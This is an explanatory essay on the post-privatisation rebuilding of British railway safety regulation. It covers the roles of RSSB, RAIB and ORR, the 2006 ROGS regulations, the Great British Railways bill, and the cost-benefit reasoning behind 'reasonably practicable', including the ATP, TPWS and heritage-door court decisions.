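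It is also hard to know how much danger each precursor represents. RSSB's Safety Risk Model uses records and expert judgement to estimate how often the precursors of about 130 kinds of accident occur and how much harm might follow. It has consistently given higher figures than Evans's method. For 2016 it put the average at 2.3 deaths a year in train collisions, derailments and overruns, against Evans's 0.9. Five people have died in such accidents since then, about 0.5 a year, which is closer to Evans's figure. But a single crash could reverse that, since the average would have been about 3.5 a year if as many people had died at Elstow as at Ladbroke Grove.

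Some precursors are so serious that even a few should prompt action. In 2022 a train took a junction at Spital, near Peterborough, so fast that it almost overturned. The driver had misunderstood a signal and accelerated as if the train were going straight on. Almost the same thing happened there in 2023, and similar incidents followed at Manor Park in 2024, twice at Grantham in 2025 and at Cambridge Junction that December. In RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), Hall warned that an absence of serious accidents "is not necessarily an indication of safety" and that the industry could not just hope such incidents would keep ending harmlessly. RAIB had written to the Office of Rail and Road after the first Grantham incident. The regulator replied that it knew of the risk and was pressing the industry to control it, but two more trains took junctions too fast before the end of the year.

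## How the regulators were rebuilt

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates accidents, wrote about the speeding train at Grantham to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which enforces safety law. In 1999 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did both jobs. Governments redistributed the work between 2001 and 2006, and most of that arrangement is still in place.

A railway run by many companies needs someone to set common standards, approve the companies, enforce the law and investigate accidents. The table shows who has done each job since privatisation.

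| Job | 1994 | Early 2001 | End of 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Railtrack's Safety and Standards Directorate | Railway Safety, a Railtrack subsidiary | Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) | RSSB |
| Approving operators | Railtrack, which itself needed the HSE's approval | HSE, with Railtrack's advice | ORR | ORR |
| Enforcing safety law | HSE | HSE | ORR | ORR |
| Investigating accidents | HSE and the police | HSE and the police | RAIB for causes, ORR and the police for offences | RAIB for causes, ORR and the police for offences |

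### What Cullen proposed

Lord Cullen published Part 2 of his Ladbroke Grove report on 20 September 2001, less than three weeks before Railtrack went into administration. It made 74 recommendations. WiredGov's *Rail Inquiries* lists their subjects, including contractors, safety cases, leadership, the HSE and the creation of separate new bodies for standards and accident investigation. The government accepted all 74 immediately, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*.

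By then Railtrack had moved its standards staff into a subsidiary, Railway Safety, which The Independent called "semi-independent". But Railtrack still owned it, and Cullen wanted a body that no single company controlled.

Cullen's case for separate investigators was more about getting witnesses to talk. After a crash, the British Transport Police and HSE inspectors sealed off the site and tried to establish whether anyone had committed a crime. Witnesses told his inquiry that this encouraged people to "clam up" and turn to lawyers. A signaller who might face a manslaughter charge has good reason to say very little, even if what they know could prevent another crash.

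Cullen was also concerned that an investigation might have to examine the HSE's own decisions as safety regulator, which it could hardly judge neutrally. The Ladbroke Grove investigation did have to examine them, and the chief inspector accepted that the inspectorate should have done more about the signals outside Paddington.

Cullen did not want to replace the HSE as safety regulator, however. One of his 74 recommendations was that it should keep the job.

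In The Irish Times' *New rail bodies needed to put safety back on track*, Louise Christian, a solicitor for families bereaved by the crash, predicted that the new safety body would be "just the same people sitting in a different place". Tony Jasper, a survivor, welcomed the independent investigators but wanted one organisation to take overall responsibility for safety.

Jasper's wish conflicted with Cullen's plan. A single organisation responsible for everything would have had to investigate itself when something went wrong. Separate bodies could check each other, but they gave a divided industry more organisations to deal with.

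### A standards body owned by the industry

The Rail Safety and Standards Board began work in April 2003. It took over the Railway Group Standards, carried out research and analysed accident data. It has no shareholders. Its members are railway companies, including the track owner, train operators, leasing companies and contractors, and they pay for most of its work.

RSSB calls itself the industry's "independent safety, standards, and research body". It is independent of any one company but not of the industry as a whole, so Christian was partly right. It cannot inspect a depot, fine a company or stop a train. Its standards still bind operators mainly through their licences, which ORR enforces.

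Industry ownership has practical advantages. A standard for the view from a driver's cab needs advice from the people who maintain signals, those who own trains and those who teach drivers, and since 1994 they have worked for different companies. RSSB brings them together. Mark Phillips, its chief executive, argues that it exists because nobody had a view of the whole railway (*The railway we're building for*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the histories of SN109 and the rail at Welham Green support him.

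Companies that must agree on a rule can delay or weaken it. After an independent review of how the industry decided on standards, RSSB set up an Industry Leadership Group, chaired by Clive Roberts, a Durham University professor. Rail UK's *Professor Clive Roberts appointed as independent chair of RSSB's Industry Leadership Group* reports that the group makes binding decisions by majority vote. One company therefore cannot block a standard on its own.

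### Investigators who do not prosecute

Parliament created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003, and it began work in October 2005, six years after the Ladbroke Grove crash. By then European law required every member state to have an independent body to investigate rail accidents. Britain already had similar bodies for aircraft and ships.

RAIB investigates accidents to find out what caused them and how to prevent others. It does not decide who was to blame or who should pay. Its inspectors can enter railway property, take away evidence and require people to answer questions. In return, the law bars RAIB from giving a witness's statement to the police or ORR without a court order.

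ORR and the police can still investigate the same accident to see whether anyone broke the law. They can share physical and technical evidence with RAIB, such as a broken component or data from a train's recorder, but they must take their own witness statements. A driver may therefore have to describe the same events to several investigators. Cullen accepted this duplication in his plan so that witnesses would speak more freely.

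RAIB makes recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. It formally sends most of them to ORR, naming the companies that ought to act. ORR must make sure that those companies consider the recommendations and act on them where appropriate, and it must tell RAIB what they did or why they did nothing. This means an official is responsible for following up each recommendation, which was never the case for Alison Forster's letter about SN109. But companies can still spend years considering a problem, as the industry has with trains taking junctions too fast.

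The separation also lets RAIB examine the regulator. In November 2016 a tram overturned on a sharp curve at Sandilands, in south London, killing seven people. Under the old arrangements, the inspectors who regulated trams would also have investigated the crash. Instead, RAIB investigated, and one of its recommendations concerned how ORR regulated tramways. ORR reviewed its approach and worked with tram companies to set up a safety and standards board of their own, according to the Department for Transport's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems*.

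### Why safety joined economic regulation

Less than three years after accepting Cullen's advice to leave safety with the HSE, the government changed its mind. In July 2004 Alistair Darling, the transport secretary, published a white paper proposing to transfer railway safety to the economic regulator, the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR). ORR was a board that had just replaced the individual Rail Regulator. Parliament approved the transfer in the Railways Act 2005, and the Railway Inspectorate moved from the HSE to ORR on 1 April 2006.

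The government wanted one regulator to consider safety, performance and cost together. Before Hatfield, the HSE could demand repairs to the rails but had no say over Railtrack's income, while the Rail Regulator could press Railtrack to cut costs without having to answer for the effect on the track.

There was also a simpler case for having fewer public bodies. Companies complained of overlapping demands, and a company could describe its track differently to the regulator that set its charges and the one that inspected its rails.

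The main argument against the merger was that a regulator responsible for controlling costs might enforce safety less strictly. ORR's economic staff press Network Rail, which owns the track, to spend less, and in 2008 they set it a target of cutting costs by about a fifth over five years. If inspectors in the same organisation decided that the cuts were making the track unsafe, they would be challenging their colleagues' work as well as Network Rail's.

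Cullen had dealt with a similar problem in 1990, when he recommended after the Piper Alpha fire that offshore safety move to the HSE from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil and gas production. An economic regulator does not promote train companies the way the department promoted oil, but keeping safety inspectors apart from officials with other aims was a large part of the reason for using the HSE in both industries. Moving railway inspectors out of the HSE also took them out of an organisation that dealt with chemical plants, factories and oil platforms, where they could learn from other industries' accidents.

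The 2005 Act gave ORR safety duties mostly copied from those of the Health and Safety Commission, which supervised the HSE. According to the *Railways Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005), ORR and the Commission had to agree on how to co-operate and exchange information, but ORR was not bound by the Commission's guidance. With the Secretary of State's consent, ORR could serve a notice demanding any information it needed for its safety work, and ignoring the notice was an offence. The Act did not let ORR set up public inquiries into accidents, because RAIB now investigated accidents, but ministers could still call an inquiry.

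Parliament also kept ORR's economic and safety work legally separate. The Railways Act 1993, as amended, gives ORR economic duties, such as promoting efficiency, but these do not apply when it carries out its safety functions. An inspector who finds a dangerous bridge can therefore order Network Rail to close it without weighing those duties.

ORR prosecuted Network Rail, which it regulates, over the Potters Bar and Grayrigg crashes, and judges fined the company £3 million and £4 million respectively. The prosecutions are some evidence against the fear that the merger would make ORR timid, but they show little about how hard its inspectors had pressed the company before the crashes. The long run without a fatal train accident from 2007 is not conclusive either, because the accident rate had already been falling for decades under other regulators.

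### The 2006 safety regulations

The safety rules changed at almost the same time as the regulators. The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, known as ROGS, came into force that April. They replaced the safety case regulations of 2000, the rules on approving new equipment and the rules on safety-critical work. They applied to trams, metros and heritage railways as well as the main line. Ministers made them under the Health and Safety at Work Act, but much of their content came from the European Union's Railway Safety Directive of 2004.

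Under ROGS, a main line company must have a safety management system, meaning its standing arrangements for finding, controlling and reviewing risks. These include training staff, assessing the risks of a change, sharing information with other companies, investigating incidents and auditing itself. Much of this had been in the old safety cases, and the change was mainly in emphasis. The system was supposed to be the way the company worked every day, with a document describing it, rather than a document in itself.

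Eastmoor Trains, the invented Leeds to Norwich operator, would now apply to ORR for a safety certificate. Part A of the certificate confirms that ORR accepts Eastmoor's safety management system in general, and Part B confirms that Eastmoor has made suitable arrangements for the network it will use. Network Rail and other affected companies have 28 days to comment. ORR has four months to decide, and Eastmoor must renew the certificate every five years. A company that manages track needs a similar document called a safety authorisation.

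The government hoped that ROGS would require less paperwork than the safety case system and let inspectors spend more time checking what companies did in practice. It estimated that the regulations would cost businesses between £5 million and £9.4 million a year.

ROGS also ended the inspectorate's routine approval of new trains, track and equipment. On many projects, the company making the change would instead appoint an independent competent person to check that the design was safe. This person could be an employee of the company if they were independent enough of the project. The Health and Safety Commission thought that whoever introduces something new is best placed to control its risks.

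Light rail operators disagreed because they feared that a builder under commercial pressure would hand over a new line with unsolved safety problems, as the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) records. Heritage railways, many of them run by volunteers, wanted the inspectorate to keep approving their works because they could not easily find or insure their own expert. Ministers let both groups keep applying under the old system until 2008.

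### A duty to co-operate as equals

The safety case regulations had required train operators to comply with the parts of the track owner's safety case that concerned them. ROGS dropped this requirement, which worried Network Rail. The Department for Transport replied that keeping it would have broken the European directive, under which companies were expected to co-operate "as equal players in a shared system".

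ROGS therefore requires companies that run trains or manage track to co-operate to keep the whole system safe. If this legal duty had existed when Great Western wrote to Railtrack about SN109, Great Western could have cited it rather than asking a favour of the company that controlled the network. The duty would have applied to both companies, and the regulator could have enforced it.

But a duty to co-operate does not settle who should act when two companies disagree. Suppose Eastmoor's drivers find a signal confusing. Eastmoor thinks Network Rail should move it, and Network Rail thinks Eastmoor should train its drivers better. They can share all their information and attend every meeting without fixing the problem. One of them has to give way, or ORR has to step in.

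ROGS also left some companies outside the certificate system. A track contractor usually works under Network Rail's authorisation, just as Railtrack's safety case had covered Balfour Beatty. The gap for train maintenance has narrowed. Since 2011, a vehicle may be used on the main line only if a national register names the organisation in charge of maintaining it, so investigators can look up who was responsible if a wagon's wheel breaks. A 2013 amendment required the organisations that maintain freight wagons to hold a certificate from an accredited body.

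### What the official reviews found

A consultancy reported in 2010 that ROGS had met most of its objectives or was on the way to doing so. Official reviews in 2016, 2021 and 2025 each concluded that the regulations were working well.

The evidence for that verdict is limited. For the 2021 review, the Department for Transport and ORR told about 400 people about an online survey and received 32 replies. Eight came from consultancies and five from train operators. No trade union or passenger group replied. Of those who responded, 74 per cent, or about 23 people, thought ROGS an effective framework for railway safety. About 9 per cent of the companies and other bodies with duties under ROGS replied, and the department acknowledged that this limited the conclusions it could draw.

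It had chosen a light review because the regulations cost businesses less than £10 million a year and the 2016 review had found little wrong. Those are reasonable grounds for deciding how much to spend on a survey, but the cost of complying with a safety rule is a poor guide to the harm a faulty rule could do.

Although 71 per cent of respondents wanted changes to ROGS, hardly any could say which, and only one gave details when the reviewers asked. Several topics did need clearer explanation, including how companies should carry out the duty to co-operate and make sure they considered rare but catastrophic events. Fifteen years after the regulations came into force, some of the people working under them were still unsure about these two problems, which were among the most important they had to solve. The reviewers recommended improving the guidance rather than changing the regulations.

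ORR itself wanted one substantial addition, the European rules on human factors that it had helped to write. These require companies to consider how people actually work when designing jobs and equipment. They should catch problems such as a warning horn that sounds the same for a yellow signal and a red one. The European Union adopted the rules in 2018, but Britain did not bring them into its own law. In 2021 ORR urged the government to do so as soon as it could.

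ORR carried out the 2025 review on the Secretary of State's behalf, so the regulator was reviewing a system it ran. ORR's *Impact of ROGS* reports that the review made 11 recommendations. The department is to take forward two amendments, one ending the annual safety reports that main line operators send to ORR and the other merging the two parts of the safety certificate. On human factors, the review recommended only that the department consult on the case for change. ORR is also updating its guidance on new digital technology, including AI.

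These reviews are useful evidence that companies can work with ROGS and do not find it very expensive, but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because none could compare the railway with one that had kept safety cases.

### Great British Railways

On 5 November 2025 the government introduced the Railways Bill, which would reverse much of the break-up. It would create Great British Railways (GBR), a publicly owned company that would take over Network Rail's track and stations and run most passenger trains in England. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) attributes the existing system's poor service to fragmentation, a lack of accountability and perverse incentives, and describes GBR as the railway's "directing mind". Under GBR, a train driver's complaint about a signal could once again go up to a manager with authority over both the driver and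 the signal.

The bill reached the House of Lords on 11 June 2026. In July peers debated sending it to Grand Committee, which examines bills away from the main chamber. One speaker pointed out that any votes could wait for the report stage, according to Westminster Brief's *Railways Bill*. In late August peers were still tabling amendments for the committee.

The bill would take a lot of economic power away from ORR. ORR (2025) set out the effects in a briefing that it revised in June 2026 as the bill moved through Parliament:

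| Subject | Before the bill | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which trains may use the track | ORR decides | GBR decides, and ORR hears appeals |
| Charges for using GBR's track | ORR sets them in a five-yearly review | GBR sets them, and ORR hears appeals |
| Money for the track | ORR runs the review that determines Network Rail's funding | The Secretary of State approves GBR's business plan, and ORR advises |
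| The track owner's licence | ORR issues and enforces it | The Secretary of State issues it, and ORR enforces parts of it |
| Health and safety | ORR regulates | ORR regulates |

ORR's monitoring would expand to cover everything GBR does, including its passenger services, and ORR would become an expert adviser to the Secretary of State. It would also continue to license freight companies, operators that run trains outside the government's contracts, and operators controlled by Scotland, Wales and other devolved authorities, and it has asked for views on changes to their licences (ORR, 2026).

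ORR lists health and safety among the functions that the bill does not directly affect. Its inspectors would keep their powers under the 1974 Act, and GBR would need ORR's approval under ROGS like any other company. ORR's *Guiding Principles for GBR HSMS* (April 2026) covers the health and safety management system that GBR will need, with chapters on managing change, interfaces and co-operation with other companies.

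However, the bill would remove much of the reason for the 2006 merger. The government moved safety regulation to ORR so that one regulator could consider money and safety together. Under the bill, ORR could still order GBR to repair a dangerous length of track, but ministers would decide how much money GBR had. That would put ORR closer to the HSE's position in 1994. ORR would be better informed than the HSE was, because it would examine GBR's business plan and advise ministers on whether the money was enough. But ministers could ignore the advice, and they would own the company that had to carry out the repair.

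### Who should write GBR's safety rules?

The Conservative peer Lord Moylan tabled an amendment to the Railways Bill intended to make ORR the sole safety regulator. The bill gives GBR the job of carrying out research and publishing advice, and the amendment would exclude "advice and standards pertaining to safety on the railways" from that job. Another amendment, from Lord Evans of Guisborough and Lord Moylan, would prevent the Secretary of State from granting GBR's licence without a recommendation from ORR on safety and standards. Both are proposals listed in UK Parliament's *Railways Bill Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), and the Lords may not accept them.

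ORR is already the only safety enforcer on the main line, so Moylan's amendment would mainly change who writes rules and advice. Railtrack's old control of the standards is a worrying precedent. GBR would own the track and run most of the trains, so freight companies and other operators would have even more reason to worry about rules written for GBR's convenience.

But GBR will have to tell its own staff and contractors how to work safely, and it will know more about its track than anyone else. Read literally, the amendment could make it harder for GBR to share that knowledge. It would also leave RSSB's position unclear, because RSSB writes standards but is not a regulator. A narrower rule could let GBR publish safety advice but stop it from imposing standards on other operators unless RSSB or ORR agreed.

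GBR will also change RSSB, because it will absorb Network Rail and the passenger companies that make up much of RSSB's membership. An industry-owned body works best as a check when no member dominates it, and GBR will be by far the largest company in the industry. GBR's share of the votes on standards may therefore matter as much as anything in Moylan's amendment.

### The interfaces that remain

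Richard Hines's *Chief Inspector's review*, part of ORR's annual safety report of July 2026, welcomes GBR as a chance to deal with long-standing weaknesses at the interfaces between organisations, but makes failures at those interfaces one of ORR's three priorities for the coming year. Hines warns that some of the most serious risks arise between operators, track managers and their suppliers, and that these risks need "active leadership, not coordination alone". The weaknesses remained even though the duty to co-operate in ROGS had been in force for twenty years.

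Great British Railways (GBR) would bring many of these interfaces inside one company, but freight operators would still use its track, contractors would still renew it, and leasing companies would still own many of its trains. The collision at Talerddig involved a Welsh operator that GBR is not due to absorb.

Hines also criticised companies whose checks showed that safety arrangements existed on paper but gave little evidence that staff carried them out. Driver training at Thames Trains had failed in the same way. Hines judged that the industry understood well why trains go too fast but had been too slow to act. Track workers were also at risk when planned protection was not in place on the day, and one had died in an incident at Radlett, in Hertfordshire.

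The reorganisation itself creates risks. Staff will move between employers, managers will take over hazards that someone else had been monitoring, and a company may overlook repairs that its predecessor had promised. Hines asked companies to show that their precautions still worked as responsibilities changed hands, and warned that ORR would be firm wherever it became unclear who was responsible for a risk.

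## What "reasonably practicable" left open to interpretation

Making one company clearly responsible for a risk does not settle how much it has to spend on reducing it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they have to work out what that means for a particular signal, door or length of track. On the railway, the biggest argument over those words was about the government's 1995 decision not to fit the whole network with Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which can brake a train without the driver.

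### The test from a coal mine

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Part of the side of an underground road had fallen and killed a miner. His widow sued his employer, which argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal found for the widow. Lord Asquith, one of the judges, said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer can refuse a precaution only if it shows that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

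This is stricter than the usual rule for public spending, under which a project goes ahead if its benefits exceed its costs. The Office of Rail and Road's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) explains that the law presumes in favour of taking a precaution, so a company may have to pay for one whose costs exceed its benefits. The company also cannot neglect one risk because it has spent heavily on another.

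Companies make most safety decisions without any arithmetic, by following industry standards and established good practice. In new or complicated cases they may use cost-benefit analysis, which puts both sides of the scales into pounds. A precaution is then reasonably practicable unless

C > F × N × V

where C is its cost, N is the number of deaths it should prevent (with injuries counted as fractions of a death), V is the value of preventing one death, and F is the disproportion factor, the number of times costs may exceed benefits before the disproportion is gross.

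V comes mainly from research into what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £25 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2.5 million to prevent one expected death. The official value in 2024 was £2,467,000.

No court has fixed F. The usual rule of thumb comes from evidence that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gave to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones. Suppose a barrier on a platform would prevent 0.1 deaths over its life, a benefit of about £247,000. The station's owner would have to spend up to £493,000 on it at a factor of 2, and up to £2.5 million at a factor of 10. The law would therefore require a £1 million barrier at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 2.

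Evans thinks the extra weight on safety is no longer needed. In 1949 there was no official value for preventing a death, and the only financial figures were compensation payments. Edwards's widow received £984, equivalent to about £27,000 in 2009. The official value of preventing a death in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. ORR has replied that if Parliament had wanted a different test, it would have used different words in the 1974 Act. Evans is also guessing at what the judges had in mind, and Asquith's test weighed the risk itself, not the compensation. But it is fair to ask why a value already based on what people would pay for safety should be multiplied by three or ten.

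### One rule, several readings

Sociologists call this kind of openness "interpretive flexibility". Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how technologies develop, used the term in 1984 to mean that different groups can see the same object as quite different things. One of their examples was the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, which athletic young men found thrilling, partly because it was dangerous, while many women and older men thought it unsafe. The two groups wanted different improvements, so inventors had no single problem to solve. The argument died down only when the low bicycle with air-filled tyres proved to be fast as well as comfortable. Pinch and Bijker called this settling of an argument "closure".

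A rule has interpretive flexibility when different parties can read it differently and still claim to comply. Two railway companies can agree on every word of the 1974 Act and still choose different values for N and F. Recent AI laws contain phrases that are just as open to interpretation.

Nobody could order cyclists to agree about bicycles, but a regulator, a court or Parliament can impose a reading of a rule on everyone. Until one of them does, the company's own reading usually stands, because the company makes the decision.

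### What a death prevented would have cost

According to Hansard (1996), British Rail estimated in 1994 that a national automatic train protection (ATP) system would cost about £759 million over 20 years. The trade magazine Strategic Risk reports that British Rail expected the system to save about 50 lives, at a cost of about £14 million per life, a figure BBC News (1999) also gives.

Evans's summary of the official figures leads to almost the same answer. He put the cost at £482 million after discounting, which gives less weight to money spent or saved in later years. The benefits came to £57 million, of which £32 million was avoided damage and disruption and £25 million was avoided deaths and injuries. At the official value of £784,000 per death, £25 million is equivalent to preventing about 32 deaths. Subtracting the £32 million of avoided damage and disruption from the cost leaves £450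 million, or about £14 million for each death prevented, which was 18 times the official value.

Some people in the industry used a higher value for railways, about £2 million, on the grounds that passengers have no control over the risk and that one crash can kill many of them. This table shows the most that a company would have had to spend to prevent one death:

| Value of preventing a death | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
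|---|---|---|---|
| £784,000 | £1.6 million | £2.4 million | £7.8 million |
| £2 million | £4 million | £6 million | £20 million |

At £14 million, ATP passes only if the higher value is combined with the highest factor. A company could reasonably object that this counts the horror of a large crash twice, in both the value and the factor.

Brian Mawhinney, the transport secretary, announced the decision in March 1995. He told Parliament that the accidents ATP could prevent accounted for about 3 per cent of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). British Rail and Railtrack had advised him that the costs far outweighed the benefits. The Health and Safety Commission agreed, and thought the money would save more lives if the industry spent it on other measures. One was a device to remind drivers who had stopped at a red signal not to set off again,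 which might give up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. Another was equipment to brake a train approaching a red signal too fast, which became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS).

These were serious reasons, and money for safety was limited. But in 1993, when the government was preparing to sell the railway, British Rail had also told the chief inspector that a "tight financial situation" and uncertainty about the future were delaying ATP. In 1995 Railtrack's safety director told him that there was no legal basis for the company to provide ATP if it was not reasonably practicable. This was correct if it meant that the law did not oblige Railtrack to fit ATP. But the duty is a minimum, and a company may do more than it requires.

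### How the answer moves

The weakest figure in the calculation was the number of deaths. British Rail's 1994 report noted that the deadliest accident of the kind ATP prevents had killed seven people, at Paisley in 1979. It acknowledged that such an accident could easily kill ten times as many, but found no ready way to quantify that possibility. Five years later, a collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people.

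Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004), in *Evaluating train protection systems*, tried to include such disasters. Their work grew out of the public inquiry into train protection that followed the Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes, and they studied the line from Paddington to Didcot, which runs through both places. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. For each year, it drew a number of accidents, based on how often trains on the line passed red signals. It then drew the severity of each accident from a record of 480, of which 400 had caused almost no harm and one had been a catastrophe. Finally, it compared what ATP would have saved over the system's life with the cost. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of ten sets of assumptions.

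ATP's benefits exceeded its costs in 10 per cent of runs under the assumptions least favourable to it, 67 per cent under the most favourable, and 48 per cent in the case the researchers thought most likely.

The discount rate strongly affected whether ATP seemed worth its cost. ATP costs a lot at the start and prevents deaths over decades, so a high rate makes it look worse. British Rail had used 8 per cent a year, at which a benefit worth £1 million in 20 years' time counts as £215,000 today, compared with £554,000 at 3 per cent. In the simulation, cutting the rate from 6 to 3 per cent and changing nothing else raised the chance that ATP would pay for itself from 36 to 48 per cent. Raising the value placed on a life from £2.5 million to £3.3 million as well increased the chance to 61 per cent.

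In the most likely case, ATP produced an average gain of £10.8 million, although slightly more than half the runs made a loss. A typical run had no catastrophe, so ATP never earned back its cost, but in a few runs it prevented a disaster and saved a great deal. Riddington and colleagues argue that traditional methods would have given a result closer to the typical run, and so a recommendation against ATP. This is doubtful, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis also uses averages, and the average here was a gain. The different result probably came more from their inputs than from their method.

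Their result also applies only to one busy line with an unusually bad record of passed signals, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the network. But it suggests that a company could honestly have decided either way on whether ATP was reasonably practicable between Paddington and Didcot. Evans told the BBC after Ladbroke Grove that the national decision had still been correct. He has since written that British Rail used a higher discount rate than anyone would now, but that it probably also underestimated the cost. These two errors have opposite effects on the result.

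### Parliament stops the argument

On 10 August 1999, eight weeks before Ladbroke Grove, ministers laid the Railway Safety Regulations 1999 before Parliament. A cost-benefit assessment of TPWS, a basic train protection system, accompanied them (Hansard, 2000). The regulations made TPWS compulsory across the network, so companies no longer had to judge whether it was worth the money. They also banned some of the oldest passenger coaches and, from 2005, hinged doors without central locking.

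Railtrack had expected TPWS to prevent about 65 per cent of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, for about 20 per cent of the cost of ATP. But Evans later put its cost at £550 million and its benefits at £99 million. By the same arithmetic as for ATP, that is about £11 million for each death prevented, nearly nine times the official value in 2002. Evans did not discount the TPWS figures, so the two results are only roughly comparable. TPWS would have failed the legal test at a factor of 3 and passed it at 10. As Evans says, Parliament sidestepped the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable.

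The official assessment had made TPWS look better, partly because the HSE valued each death prevented at £2.65 million. Within a few years of the regulations, the HSE had stopped encouraging the use of any figure above the one for roads, then £1.14 million (Hansard, 2002). Researchers had found that people valued preventing a death on the railway about as highly as one on the road, even just after Ladbroke Grove.

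Even so, there was a good reason to prescribe TPWS, because it needs equipment on both the track and the trains, and privatisation had divided these between companies. Suppose Railtrack would have to pay £600,000 to fit one route, Eastmoor Trains would have to pay £400,000 to fit its trains, and the complete system would prevent deaths and injuries worth £500,000. The total cost is twice the benefit, well within a factor of 3, so a single owner would probably have to go ahead. But neither company's spending achieves anything unless the other company fits its half too. Each can say that its own half is not reasonably practicable until the other commits, whereas a fixed rule with a deadline commits both at once.

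Other governments also required train protection when its estimated costs exceeded its benefits. In 2008 the United States Congress ordered railways to install a similar system after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, although officials estimated that its safety benefits would be only 5 per cent of its costs. By 2009 the Netherlands had fitted automatic train protection to 99 per cent of its track and Germany to 90 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in the United Kingdom, not counting TPWS.

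The industry installed TPWS in 2002 and 2003. Choosing the cheaper device first was defensible, but it largely decided the next choice too, because TPWS worked well enough to make a better system harder to justify. In March 2001, Lord Cullen and John Uff's joint report on train protection had called for regulations requiring full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 kilometres an hour (100 miles an hour), according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. Brightmine reports that they had found little evidence of long-term planning in train protection. An industry report the next year calculated that the faster programme would cost £75 million for each further life saved, since TPWS already prevented most of the accidents. The government accepted that argument.

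### The Hogwarts Express goes to court

West Coast Railway Company, the country's largest operator of heritage train tours, runs the Jacobite, a steam service from Fort William that many people know as the Hogwarts Express. The train's old coaches have hinged doors, which a person opens by lowering the window and reaching outside for the handle. Each door has an inside bolt that the company's stewards operate, instead of central locking.

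The 1999 regulations ban such doors on trains carrying fare-paying passengers, but let the regulator grant exemptions after considering all the circumstances. West Coast had one that ran until March 2023. ORR announced well in advance that after that date it would grant exemptions only in exceptional cases, such as when an operator had an engineering solution as safe as central locking. In its view, the ban, unlike the duties in the 1974 Act, was not qualified by "reasonably practicable". The fixed rule was meant to end arguments about proportion, but West Coast made one when it applied for another exemption. It argued that its stewards made the doors just as safe and that the cost was out of proportion to a "vanishingly small risk".

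ORR refused, and the company took it to the High Court. In December 2023 Mrs Justice Thornton (2023) rejected all five of the company's grounds in *R (WCRC) v ORR*. Much of her reasoning was that the decision was ORR's to make. A judge reviewing a regulator's decision checks whether it was lawful rather than making it again. Parliament had given the power to grant exemptions to a specialist regulator, so she allowed ORR a wide margin on technical questions. The company had to show its method was safe enough, because it had the information about its own trains, and ORR was entitled to find its evidence inadequate.

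The company also had to explain two incidents. In October 2020 one of its trains left York with a door open, and in June 2022 a passenger at Reading got past a steward and stepped off a moving train. Thornton thought it was common sense that a system that locked every door at once was generally safer than one that relied on each steward.

The evidence on cost was thinner. ORR calculated that fitting central locking to four 12-carriage trains, the most any heritage operator was thought to run in a day, would cost about £1.4 million. Thornton noted that this was well below the official value of preventing a death, then about £2 million. But that comparison justifies the locks only if they would prevent roughly one death. If they would prevent 0.1 deaths over their lifetime, the benefit is about £200,000, a seventh of the cost. ORR said its cost study had not tried to estimate the risk of a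 death on West Coast's trains, and that the company should have done so. West Coast had sent a risk assessment, but ORR did not consider it good enough. Nobody had produced a reliable estimate of how many deaths the locks would prevent, and West Coast lost largely because it was responsible for producing one.

In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, by contrast, the court decides for itself whether a further precaution was reasonably practicable, and the company has to prove that it was not. But prosecutions usually follow an accident.

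### Many companies, each with its own scales

Flexible duties have advantages. Greater Anglia, a train operator, planned to spend about £20 million on work such as extending platforms and moving signals so that it could run longer trains. When the forecast cost rose sharply, it made more use of software on its new trains that opens only the doors beside a platform, which was cheaper and quicker. A rule requiring longer platforms would have prevented this. A general duty also still applies when technology changes, while a detailed rule can outlast its purpose or come to serve a new one. By 2014 ORR thought it could repeal the ban on hinged doors, because commuter trains no longer had them. It changed its mind after two passengers died, in 2016 and 2018, when they put their heads out of the windows of such doors.

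Fixed rules are easier to follow and enforce, and they treat competitors alike. Locomotive Services, a rival of West Coast, told the court that it had spent six years fitting central locking and had passed the cost on in its fares, while West Coast kept its costs down by refusing to fit it. If each company decides what is reasonably practicable, one that thinks the duty requires more can lose business to one that thinks it requires less.

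In 2024 the Office of Rail and Road began reviewing how companies interpreted "reasonably practicable". Its review, published in March 2025, covered 22 passenger and freight operators as well as leasing companies, a manufacturer and others. Most of those with legal duties did consider whether a precaution was reasonably practicable, but only about half could give an example where they had used numbers to decide. Few had a usual disproportion factor, though Transport for London and ScotRail both used 3. Consultants found that Network Rail had no agreed factor except for level crossings, and they found no cost-benefit assessment behind its programme to protect track workers. Some companies said they lacked the skills to do the calculation.

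Some variation is reasonable, since a small operator with simple risks may not need a calculation. But ORR does not routinely examine these decisions, so it might never find out that one company used a factor of 2 where another used 10. Companies could also consult three sets of official guidance, from ORR, the HSE and the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). ORR withdrew its own to reduce the confusion.

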